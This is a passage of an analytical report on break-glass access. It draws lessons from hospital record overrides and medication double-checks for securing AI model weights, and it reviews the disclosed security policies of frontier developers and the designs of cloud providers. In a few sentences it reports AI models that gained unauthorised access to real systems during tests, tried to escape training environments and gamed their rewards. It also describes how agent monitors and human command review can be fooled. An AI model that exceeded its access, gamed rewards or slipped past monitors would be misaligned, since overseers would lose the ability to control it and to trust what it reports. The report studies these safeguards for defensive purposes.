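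Hospitals have a similar problem with the cabinets that dispense medicines on wards. A pharmacist normally verifies a prescription before a nurse takes the medicine, but the nurse can override the cabinet and skip this check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent overrides. The studies it covers suggest that conflicting procedures, confusion about what staff may override, too little training and queues at the cabinet contribute to the problem. One suggested remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions in time, so that nurses have less need to override.

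Some hospitals add a break-glass (override) prompt to the records of all employees who are also patients, and to those employees' close relatives' records, to keep colleagues from looking. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* notes that HIPAA's privacy rule doesn't require this. It argues that universal prompts take time from patients, and that hospitals should protect only the employees who ask for it. It still describes prompts as useful when outside users, such as another hospital's emergency department, open sensitive records.

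The AMA represents the people who have to click through the prompts, and it gives no figure for the time they lose. An employee may also not think to ask for protection until a colleague has already looked at their record. But the AMA's argument is sound where a prompt mostly interrupts legitimate work, and it supports the SL5 draft's choice to leave a laboratory's lower-risk models outside the enclaves.

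### A narrower restriction in Porto

Hospital S. João in Porto, Portugal, restricted only genetic reports, because a 2005 Portuguese law protects genetic information. The hospital named 11 doctors who could read these reports freely. Any other doctor who tried to open one saw a warning and could either turn back or continue and give a reason. Each week, the doctor's superior received a summary by email.

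Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues (2010), in *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, analysed 15 weeks of logs from May to August 2009. Doctors outside the authorised group tried to open a genetic report 385 times. They continued in 208 cases (54%) and stopped in the other 177. Urgency was the most common reason for continuing, and in 32% of cases doctors wrote their own reason. Doctors also commonly answered that they should belong to the authorised group, so the permissions may not have fitted the work in Porto either.

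Users therefore turned back in almost half of the attempts after seeing a warning with a "continue" button. That is a lot for such a weak barrier, but the deterrent effect may be smaller than this share suggests. The 385 attempts came from 130 people, of whom 83 continued at least once and 98 turned back at least once, so at least 51 did both. Some may have judged each case separately. Others may have turned back in confusion and continued soon after, since Farinha and colleagues warn that users unfamiliar with the prompt could mistake it for an error and try several times.

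The comparison with the previous year is also uncertain. In the same weeks of 2008, before the hospital added the warning, doctors outside the group opened genetic reports about 186 times. In 2009 they overrode the warning 208 times, but the number of genetic reports had tripled, so such access fell from 17% to about 6% of the number of reports. (Farinha and colleagues give 11% for 2009 because they also count attempts where the doctor turned back.) The warning probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the archive kept growing and doctors have less reason to open old reports.

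In *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013) later used logs of the feature to look for problems in its design. They argue that such logs can reveal security and usability problems quickly without disturbing users. But someone has to read the logs, which was feasible in Porto because the whole hospital had only about 14 overrides a week.

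### Reading the logs

Norway's code for information security in healthcare requires hospitals to follow up every use of emergency access as a deviation from normal procedure. Eight hospitals could do this for 67 cases a month, but could hardly do it for the 54,096 general overrides, many of which had a standard or unclear reason. If an auditor spent five minutes on each override at Sørlandet, the trust would need about nine full-time auditors. Magnussen and Stavik simulated the problem in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* and found that a complete audit of overrides would be unfeasible at a large hospital. Even checking a few percent would be a very large job.

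The full log, which includes ordinary views, is much longer. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan's health system collected over four million access records in one week. At one minute per record, checking them would take about 1,700 people a full working week. Hospitals therefore often check the log only after a complaint or when the patient is famous.

Software can reduce the work by setting aside accesses that have an obvious explanation, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the record, as in *Explanation-Based Auditing*. But even if software set aside 99% of Michigan's accesses, people would still have to check 40,000 a week. Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018), in *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass’ Policies in Hospitals*, sorted more than 60,000 transactions at a large university medical centre into plausible and questionable, so the hospital's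 data protection officer could concentrate on the questionable ones instead of drawing random samples. Stark and colleagues had the results checked by hand inside the hospital and by outside experts, but even an expert can't always tell from a log why someone opened a record.

Comparing users with their colleagues is another way to find misuse. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) applies this idea to break-glass access at the Academic Medical Center, a large Dutch hospital. Its method divides users into groups, builds a profile of each group and measures how far each person departs from it. Experts at the hospital found the results useful for investigating suspicious behaviour. However, the method is weak where deviance has become normal, because a careless employee does not stand out in a department that overrides the limits carelessly.

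A trial in Oslo suggests that such software may find little. Developers described 17 suspicious patterns and tested eight on about 7.3 million record views, scoring each view. According to Hystad, 150 views scored especially high, and the hospital referred 29 to managers. He asks why the number was so low when at least 13.6% of users in the surveys had admitted to looking at records without a professional reason. The surveys may have covered a much longer period than the trial, which would explain part of the gap, but the software may also have missed most of the snooping.

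Acting on an access log within hours may strongly deter misuse, at least by employees who are merely curious and want to keep their jobs. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a trial with 444 employees whom a large academic medical centre's software had flagged in 2018 for opening records without permission. The hospital sent 219 of them a warning the same night and did nothing about the rest. About 2% of the warned employees opened records without permission again, compared with about 40% of the others.

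But logging also deters legitimate users. In one Norwegian survey, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the system would record it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them. A doctor who avoids a record may miss an allergy, and an engineer worried about how a command will look in an audit may similarly skip the test that would have found the fault.

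Another way to reduce the auditor's work is to limit what each override opens. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a signed token for emergency access to health records. The token specifies what the user may see and for how long, and the records system enforces both limits. The paper offers a design but no evidence about how often staff would request tokens or how readily hospitals would issue them.

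### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" and the second looks at the syringe and agrees.

Suppose a nurse catches 90 out of 100 errors. An equally careful second nurse who checks independently would catch nine of the remaining ten, leaving one. If the second nurse instead accepts the first nurse's word without checking in 80% of cases, about eight errors get through. Either way, the hospital pays for two nurses and its records show two signatures.

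Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1%) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). For the other 231, they checked incompletely or not at all.

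The nurses almost always did the required second check, but almost never in the way that makes it useful. Where the policy required a double-check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between doses with and without one. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours of work per thousand doses.

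Thirty-six independent checks are too few to show whether second checks work. The study also covered doses for which the policy didn't require a second check. Nurses asked for one anyway in about a quarter of these cases, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because she is unsure gets a more attentive check than one who needs a signature. More careful nurses may also ask more often, and might have made fewer errors anyway. Being observed may have affected the results too, since people tend to follow rules more closely when watched.

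Other research has not settled the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Alain Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Most also did not report whether the checks were independent, so a hospital couldn't use these studies to decide whether to drop or improve its double-checks.

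### Repeated warnings

Approvers and monitors may also stop paying attention to warnings they see too often. Hospitals have studied this problem in software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions or reminds them of overdue care. Doctors can override most of these alerts with a click. According to *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, which covers 611 emergency doctors over 18 months, these overrides are widely considered the main reason the software prevents less harm than it could.

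Doctors may dismiss alerts because they become desensitised to an alert over months, or because they get so many alerts, most of them useless, that they can't pick out the important ones. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, tested both explanations with records from 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. It also fell by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient. But clinicians didn't become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, and a heavy workload by itself made no difference.

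These results are observational, and clinicians who receive many reminders may have sicker patients for whom the reminders are less appropriate. Still, the results suggest that an approver's attention depends more on the content of the warnings than on how long she has been reading them. If every request for a live session includes the same paragraph about the risk of theft, she will probably stop reading it. A request that shows how much data the requesting team has already taken out of the enclave gives her new information each time.

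### From patient records to model weights

Hospitals allow overrides because a patient can die within minutes if staff are refused access. Hystad cites Røstad's observation that most safety-critical systems refuse access in case of doubt, while health systems grant it. An AI laboratory that refuses a live session usually loses time and money, so it can be much stricter. The Norwegian figures therefore poorly predict how often a laboratory would grant exceptions. They are also more than a decade old, and hospitals may have improved their permissions since.

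The size of the possible loss differs even more, so a laboratory could not tolerate a rate of misuse that a hospital could. Suppose 1% of overrides are harmful and nobody catches them in time. At Sørlandet, that would affect about 336 patients' records in two months. This is serious, but each breach affects one person and the hospital can keep operating. If a laboratory grants 24 sessions a year and each has a 1% chance of leading to the theft of a model, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 21% (1 − 0.99^24).

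Like the 14 overrides a week in Porto, 24 sessions are few enough to review individually. Each review would take more work, because a session can contain hundreds of commands and gigabytes of output, whereas a doctor's override opens one record. Comparing users with their peers would work badly because there are so few users and their work is meant to be unusual. An email warning would mostly help against colleagues who take careless shortcuts. It wouldn't deter a foreign spy, who expects to face consequences only if someone identifies him.

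The explanation for the overrides applies to AI laboratories better than the number of overrides does, because ill-fitting rules can produce routine exceptions without any emergency. At Sørlandet, five reasons accounted for 87% of all overrides, and the trust could in principle have given those staff suitable permissions. A laboratory that replaced recurring sessions with signed programs would probably eliminate a smaller share of its exceptions, since a researcher's questions repeat less than a secretary's tasks. To identify the recurring sessions, the laboratory would need to know which numbers the researcher looked at and what she did next, since reasons chosen from a menu would not be enough.

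Double-checking would be harder in an enclave than on a ward, because an improvised command has no written prescription to check it against. The second person would depend on the researcher's explanation, so the check would almost inevitably be primed. She would at least have fewer checks to do than a nurse, and her presence could deter the researcher from stealing data even if she didn't understand every line, because he couldn't be sure which lines she understood.

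## What frontier AI developers have disclosed about deadlines and security rules

Like the hospitals, Anthropic requires a second person to approve certain risky actions, including access to its model weights. The company described this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a new set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is part of a scale in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document about the safeguards its models need. That scale is separate from the RAND scale that includes the similarly named SL3.

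Several of the disclosed cases show what a developer did when a safety or security rule conflicted with its schedule, though none is known to have involved granting emergency interactive access.

### Who can reach the weights

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee requesting access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization. The permission then expires automatically. The second person's authorization resembles the dual authorization in the SL5 draft, but the description doesn't mention anyone checking the commands the employee runs afterward.

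Anthropic also allows only approved software on employees' devices, whereas the SL5 draft would apply that restriction to the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic's description includes no ban on interactive code on those machines, so an approved engineer who works interactively is probably following the rules, and her eager access would not be an exception.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) says that staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and that systems containing weights accept only company-approved devices. For public safety, Anthropic redacted part of the report's entry on two-person approval. The list of rules may be out of date, since *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the next report, notes changes to the appendix on weight security.

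Anthropic called its first limits on outbound data preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower them until a thief would struggle to copy a model unnoticed, but gave no figure. Setting the limits forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems. By August 2026, its computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

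Anthropic has been slower to separate its staff from the weights. Its policy change log (Anthropic, 2026) records that in October 2024 it planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access and to give researchers tools that worked without direct access. Almost two years later, it said it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, which implies that some remained. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), in February 2026 the company considered a pilot in which all internal research and training would go through a programming interface "rather than interaction with raw model weights", but it chose two other projects.

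These documents don't show how OpenAI or Google DeepMind control access, and their practices may differ from Anthropic's. In May 2025, one critic of Anthropic's policy judged that other developers had made weaker security commitments, though a company's security can be better than its commitments.

In a talk that month, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, roughly estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might be doing some SL4 work, and that some were much further behind (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. This is one person's estimate, no laboratory had publicly stated its level, and her project exists to strengthen security. But press reports in December 2026 still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so she was probably not too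 pessimistic.

### Exceptions and routine approvals

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had open exceptions when the company announced it. In a list of planned improvements in its 2025 account of the standard, Anthropic said it wanted to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and get better metrics on whether staff resolved exceptions on time. It didn't say how many exceptions there were or which controls they affected. An organisation with more than 100 new controls will almost inevitably have some, and many may be as minor as an old laptop that can't run the approved-software check.

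Anthropic has published an exception procedure for a different rule, under which it aimed to audit new models for dangerous tendencies, including some models that only its own staff use. Its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use of internal models before the audit is complete. The company must then finish the audit and seek another approval within a reasonable period, and it examines these decisions in its public risk reports.

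This procedure has a named approver, a second decision and some outside visibility, which is more than the SL5 draft provides for interactive code. But a team that expects approval has little reason to schedule its audit early, and "reasonable" does not set an enforceable deadline. Anthropic retired the goal containing this procedure in October 2026, so it may no longer apply.

The February risk report also shows how approvals can become a formality. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks an employee before running a command that isn't on the employee's list of permitted commands. Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands employees review are harmless. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking.

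Approving an agent's command is far less serious than opening a session on protected weights, and Anthropic was only guessing at why its employees paid so little attention. But if employees at a company that studies how such agents misbehave stop reading commands because earlier ones were harmless, people approving access sessions might do the same.

Anthropic also had a supervisor model check for dangerous actions afterwards. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor examined at least 10% of the agent's edits and commands, and it flagged about 10,000 a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and software summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. In a test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks. Anthropic didn't test the second model, so the chance that a real attack would reach the researcher is unknown, but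 it can't be higher than the supervisor's detection rate.

A safeguard can also be missing for months without a documented exception. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. If nobody approved the gap, it resembles the Treasury's unchecked payments more than NASA's waivers. The gap began the same month the company first deployed models with these filters, so an announcement that a safeguard is active doesn't prove that it covers every system.

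### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard effective May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced ASL-3. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to May 22. The earlier version of the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it was meant to stop. The new version, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

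Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. The term includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore doesn't cover theft of the weights by an engineer who is eligible to ask for a second person's approval, even if she never asks. Such engineers are also the people most likely to request a live session, though they still need the second approval.

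According to critics, Anthropic reasoned that weight theft adds little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses, such as amateurs using a model to help build weapons. The critics replied that a stolen model could spread widely and reach people with worse intentions. They also noted that Anthropic hadn't said how many employees could request access, so the exclusion might cover much of its technical staff. Organised criminals, whom the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account. Two-person approval partly addresses this, since a thief with one stolen account would still have to deceive a second person.

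Critics also suspected that Anthropic's security had not met the old wording and that the company had weakened the standard in time for the launch. No public evidence settles this. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were impractical to keep. Or it may have realised, while preparing the announcement, that it couldn't honestly promise to stop a determined employee with access. Anthropic also hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, only that it couldn't rule this out.

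Anthropic changed the rule instead of granting an exception. The exclusion had no expiry date, and the company repeated it in the February 2026 risk report. An auditor who counted exceptions to ASL-3 would have missed this exclusion. The launch probably made Anthropic compare the rule's wording with its own practice that month, but the timing alone is not enough to show that the deadline decided the outcome.

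### Other rules that changed

A smaller case from 2024 shows more clearly how a missed deadline can lead to a looser rule. Anthropic's policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. It finished one round three days late, which it said had allowed better tests, and then changed the policy to extend the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The reason is plausible, since hurried tests can miss dangerous abilities, and Anthropic disclosed the delay itself. But it doubled the interval after missing the deadline by only three days.

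Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Under the previous policy, it had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead relies on regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

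Anthropic gave several reasons. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a third-party summary of its explanation, the thresholds for dangerous abilities had proved ambiguous and governments had acted slowly. It also argued that it might be unable to reach the higher security levels alone, citing RAND's view that stopping top state attackers would require help from the national security community. Its February risk report called its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid".

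The argument about acting alone has some force, because a developer that stops for years while its rivals continue may lose its influence over how the technology develops. However, a company could use the same argument to relax almost any burdensome rule while it has a serious competitor. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique by Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the new version left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That leaves the decision to the company's managers at the time, who will also be dealing with the deadline.

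This too was a change to the rule. The pressure came more from competition and the difficulty of the security work than from any single release date.

Security projects also compete with each other for staff. Anthropic set itself a deadline of May 15, 2026 to analyse what its research would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks. It moved the deadline to September 30 to put the resources into hardening its existing systems. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it broadly achieved the project's aims and built prototype environments to measure the loss in productivity. It hasn't published the size of that loss, which would help predict how often researchers in a Weight Enclave would ask for exceptions. The goal was voluntary, and Anthropic made a reasonable case that the other work would improve safety more.

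Anthropic's roadmap sets a target of July 1, 2027 for its main security hardening work, but the company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the models would be most useful to a thief several months before the company expects to finish improving its defences.

Evidence of schedule pressure at the other two companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is thinner and mostly concerns testing. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical article from May 2025, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It also says that Google DeepMind published no safety report for its flagship model for weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether these were exceptions, rule changes or neither without knowing what each company's internal rules required.

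### When developers stopped work

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. Later that month, OpenAI said it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until August 28.

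OpenAI made its rules stricter and then enforced them against work in progress. How much of a burden this was depends on how much of that work failed the new controls.

Anthropic also paused some work that summer. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks on which a model practises and is rewarded for success. During that pause, it built software to detect attempts to break out of the environments. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better software. Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept work paused if it had not met the new requirement.

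Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month in April, before these incidents became known. Its teams were creating environments faster than reviewers could check them, and some training runs had accidentally broken a rule against training on the model's written reasoning. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems and readmitted them only after repairs. This is the clearest published case of a developer responding to a growing review queue by stopping new submissions instead of lowering the standard. The freeze was only partly successful, because human reviewers later dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training.

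Security work also took priority over research that spring. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left their usual training work to help. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. In February, the company had discarded three days of training on one model because the model had learned to game its rewards.

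These cases weaken the argument that a frontier developer could never accept the delay of waiting for a signed program. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks, much longer than the two-and-a-half-day wait in the earlier example. However, senior managers probably made the decisions to pause, with the whole company's reputation in mind. A tired custodian might receive a request for a live session on a Friday evening, when only one team's work seems to be at stake.

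Most of the pauses also followed visible harm or mistakes. The April freeze came before the summer's incidents, but it too began after staff had noticed faults. Weight theft may leave no visible sign, so these cases are weak evidence that a developer would halt risky access sessions in time.

A developer can delay a release without stopping work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered OpenAI's slower release of Astra and an internal Anthropic model that the company had no plans to release. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but its weights still need protection, and researchers may still want direct access to them. An AI analyst told Axios that if Anthropic didn't commit to an internal pause, it would most likely reach human-level AI first. A manager who believed this about a competitor would find it harder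 to delay an important run over an unsigned program.

### What developers choose to disclose

Anthropic appears in most of these cases partly because it publishes more relevant detail. Critics could identify the insider exclusion because the company posts each new version of its policy and marks the changes. A developer that kept its rules private could make the same change without attracting criticism, so counting public reversals would make the more open company look worse.

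Developers also decide how to present what they disclose, so published cases probably overstate how often they enforce their rules and understate how often they grant exceptions. A pause shows that a company takes safety seriously, while a list of open security exceptions would embarrass it and might help an attacker. Anthropic published its account of the April freeze after the summer's incidents and argued that its earlier investment had probably prevented worse behaviour. That may be true, but the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

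Some of this secrecy is justified. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and the trust that oversees the company, so people who have seen the full version can check the company against it. But a company could publish how many exceptions were open, and how old they were, without revealing which controls they affected. Those figures would show whether it was closing its exceptions or renewing them.

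## Designs for emergency access to weights

Cloud computing companies must let engineers repair running systems without giving them free access to the data inside, and several have published their methods. Google and Microsoft grant emergency access under tight conditions, while Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Apple have built systems that no employee can log in to. The companies wrote these accounts partly to reassure customers. The accounts describe how access should work but give no figures for how often anyone uses it, and they mostly cover finished services, which change less than a model in training.

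### Google's production systems

*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), by two Google engineers, describes the company's approach of the same name to changing production, the machines that run live services. Every change must be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made by an engineer through a break-glass mechanism that leaves an audit trail. Part of the argument is that outages become more likely as more engineers have access. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one outage is about 1.4% for a team of 14, but 75% for 1,400 engineers. Google's own estimate, based on a sample of past outages, is that the approach could have prevented or softened about 13% of those it covers. This estimate concerns reliability rather than theft.

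In normal work, an engineer uses a *safe proxy*, a program that runs commands from a fixed set for her. The proxy runs harmless commands immediately and holds risky ones until a colleague approves them. If the proxy can't do what she needs, she can ask to join the group with direct access, typically for less than a day. A colleague must approve her request, and for sufficiently sensitive services the request must refer to an ongoing production emergency. A security team audits every grant for the most critical services and looks for ways to avoid needing another. Google (2024) calls grants for its most sensitive roles "exceedingly rare" but gives no count.

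Google's engineers used to have something close to eager access. They administered machines through SSH, a tool that opens a command line on a remote computer and lets the user run almost anything. Google first logged all SSH use centrally, then stopped most staff from opening a command line by themselves. It built narrow tools for teams that always ran the same few commands. For teams that couldn't predict their commands, it provided a proxy that accepts any command once a second person has approved it. A few low-level infrastructure teams could still use the command line with a colleague's approval, because proxies weren't practical for the hardest faults.

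One exception lets an engineer act without a second person when a failure locks everyone out. The engineer uses keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the whole session. A laboratory might need something similar if its approval system broke, but the key would only have to restore that system, not give access to the weights.

Google's history suggests that a laboratory could replace most, though perhaps not all, interactive access with narrower tools. Google had more reason to keep emergency access than a laboratory would, because an outage affects its users within seconds. For the same reason, Google lets staff use tools that directly access cloud customers' data during outages, and logs their justifications.

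### Microsoft's Lockbox

Microsoft's engineers have no permanent privileges on the systems behind Microsoft 365, its office software. An engineer who needs access applies through a system called Lockbox. According to Microsoft, Lockbox checks that she has an eligible account, the right role and a business justification, that the resource is within her work, and that she isn't asking for more than the maximum time. A manager must also approve the request. Even then, she can run only certain commands, so she might be able to look up a mailbox's settings but not change them.

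Customers can add their own approval through Customer Lockbox. A request expires if the customer doesn't answer within 12 hours, and approved access lasts at most four hours. On Azure, the company's cloud platform, a request instead stays open for four days, and on Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business applications, engineers get eight hours of access.

On Azure, Microsoft bypasses customer approval in emergencies such as a major outage. It describes these "break glass" events as rare and says most don't require access to customer data, again without giving a number. Directions on Microsoft (2026) also notes that Lockbox has emergency and legal exceptions. Engineers therefore don't need the customer's approval in the cases where they are under the most pressure. The summary of security progress in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company removed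 1.4 million unused applications, but gives no figure for emergency access.

### Systems without operator access

AWS gives its staff no way to log in to the servers in its Nitro System, which run customers' virtual machines, or to read those machines' memory. Engineers maintain the servers through a limited set of commands, none of which can reach customer data. AWS admits that in rare cases engineers can't debug a subtle fault where it occurs, so they work with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. The company thinks the inconvenience is worth it, and adds that the design forces it to test more thoroughly before release.

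The evidence for Nitro is better than for most such claims, although much of it comes through AWS. In his presentation *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Amazon engineer Wilson (2026) cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group and a contractual commitment to customers. He also describes a new component that separates virtual machines and comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked mathematical proof. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that restrictions on operators are hard for outsiders to verify. It adds that even when operators can't log in to a cloud service, someone can usually still shut it down, duplicate it or change its security settings.

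Apple built Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models on requests from its customers' devices, without a remote command line or debugging tools. Even during a severe outage, its engineers get only logs and measurements that the company specified and audited in advance. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that a company may have good control over who can use a break-glass interface, but that limiting what they do while using it is exceptionally difficult. In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres with the same ban on privileged access, though Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

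| System | Who approves emergency access | How long it lasts | What can bypass the usual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's most critical services | A second authorised employee | Typically less than a day | A lockout, using offline keys |
| Microsoft services with Customer Lockbox | Microsoft, then the customer | Up to four hours (Microsoft 365) or eight (Power Platform) | On Azure, an emergency bypasses the customer |
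| AWS Nitro | Nobody can | No access | No route |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Nobody can | No access | No route |

AWS and Apple show that a large service can run without an emergency login, but their problem is easier than a laboratory's. AWS can often reproduce a fault on other hardware, but a fault in a training run may lie in the weights themselves, and reproducing it would require another copy of the weights the laboratory is protecting. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model might keep its weights inaccessible even to itself from the start of training. However, their design covers only inference, not training or interpretability research.

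### Time limits

If a researcher opens a session at 2 p.m. with a four-hour limit, then at 6 p.m. the system should revoke her permission, stop every program she started and close the session's outbound link. Revoking the permission alone may not be enough, since on many computers a running program continues after its owner loses access. If she needs more time, she makes a new request explaining what she found, what she still has to check and why a signed program can't check it.

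Automatic expiry closes forgotten accounts and gives a thief less time to use the researcher's stolen credentials. Requests should expire too, as Microsoft's do. Otherwise, a custodian who finds a four-day-old request on Monday might approve a session for an emergency that ended on Friday.

A time limit doesn't stop data from leaving before the deadline or undo a hidden change to the weights. Under the cap of 1 megabyte per second assumed earlier, four hours is enough to send out 1.4% of a one-terabyte model. If the limit is too short, such as one hour for a five-hour diagnosis, the approvers will get four renewal requests in an afternoon and probably stop reading them closely. Easy renewals can also make a few short exceptions nearly permanent, as the renewal model showed. It would be better to set the limit at the length of a typical diagnosis and require a different pair of approvers for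 any extension.

### Two approvers

Dual authorization helps if the second approver would catch unwarranted requests that the first one misses. Suppose each approver, deciding alone, would approve 20% of unwarranted requests. If they decide independently, both will approve 4% (20% × 20%). If the second approver copies the first approver half the time and otherwise decides independently, she will approve 60% of the unwarranted requests that the first approved (½ + ½ × 20%), so 12% will pass both (20% × 60%). If she always copies the first approver, 20% will pass, the same as with one approver.

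A team can resubmit a refused request. If it submits the same unwarranted request ten times and the approvers judge each submission independently, a 4% chance of approval per attempt becomes a 34% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.96^10).

| How often the second approver copies the first | Unwarranted requests passed | Chance that one of ten attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4% | 34% |
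| Half the time | 12% | 72% |
| Always | 20% | 89% |

The 20% figure is invented, and ten independent attempts are unlikely because approvers who refuse a request once will usually refuse it again. The attempts are closer to independent if the team can ask a different pair of approvers each time. Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST's advice that organisations should consider rotating approvers to make collusion harder, but rotation can also make repeated attempts more independent. A laboratory can rotate approvers safely if every request shows its earlier refusals and the reasons for them.

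Requiring two approvers also blocks more justified requests. If each approver independently refuses 10% of them, the pair refuses 19%. These refusals give honest researchers a reason to resubmit or look for a way around the system.

In practice, the approvers may not be independent. In Google's published guidance, *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or someone standing over her desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or auditing a share of approvals independently. They think a two-person system has little value unless approvers are free to refuse. The hospital nurses who double-checked medicines had a related problem, since they almost always knew the first nurse's answer before they looked.

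An attacker may also control both approvers' computers. Barrett and colleagues consider this a key weakness of multi-person approval, because coworkers usually use the same kind of centrally managed machine, so an intruder who can break into one can probably break into another. To counter this, Google has the person making a risky request confirm it on a separate, hardened phone. The draft forbids wireless devices inside an SL5 facility, so a laboratory would need a separate wired device there.

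Approvers can judge a narrow request better than a broad one. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend approving specific operations where possible and reserving broad access for unusual emergencies. In a live session, this would mean approving each command, which Google's proxies allow but which would slow the work.

A laboratory can address most of NIST's concern about dual authorization in public-safety emergencies by requiring two people to grant access but only one to end it. Any custodian should be able to end a session, shut the outbound link or halt a training run, because none of these exposes the weights. It is hard to think of an emergency in which someone must read the weights within minutes to protect the public. If a deployed model is causing harm, the laboratory can switch it off and investigate afterwards.

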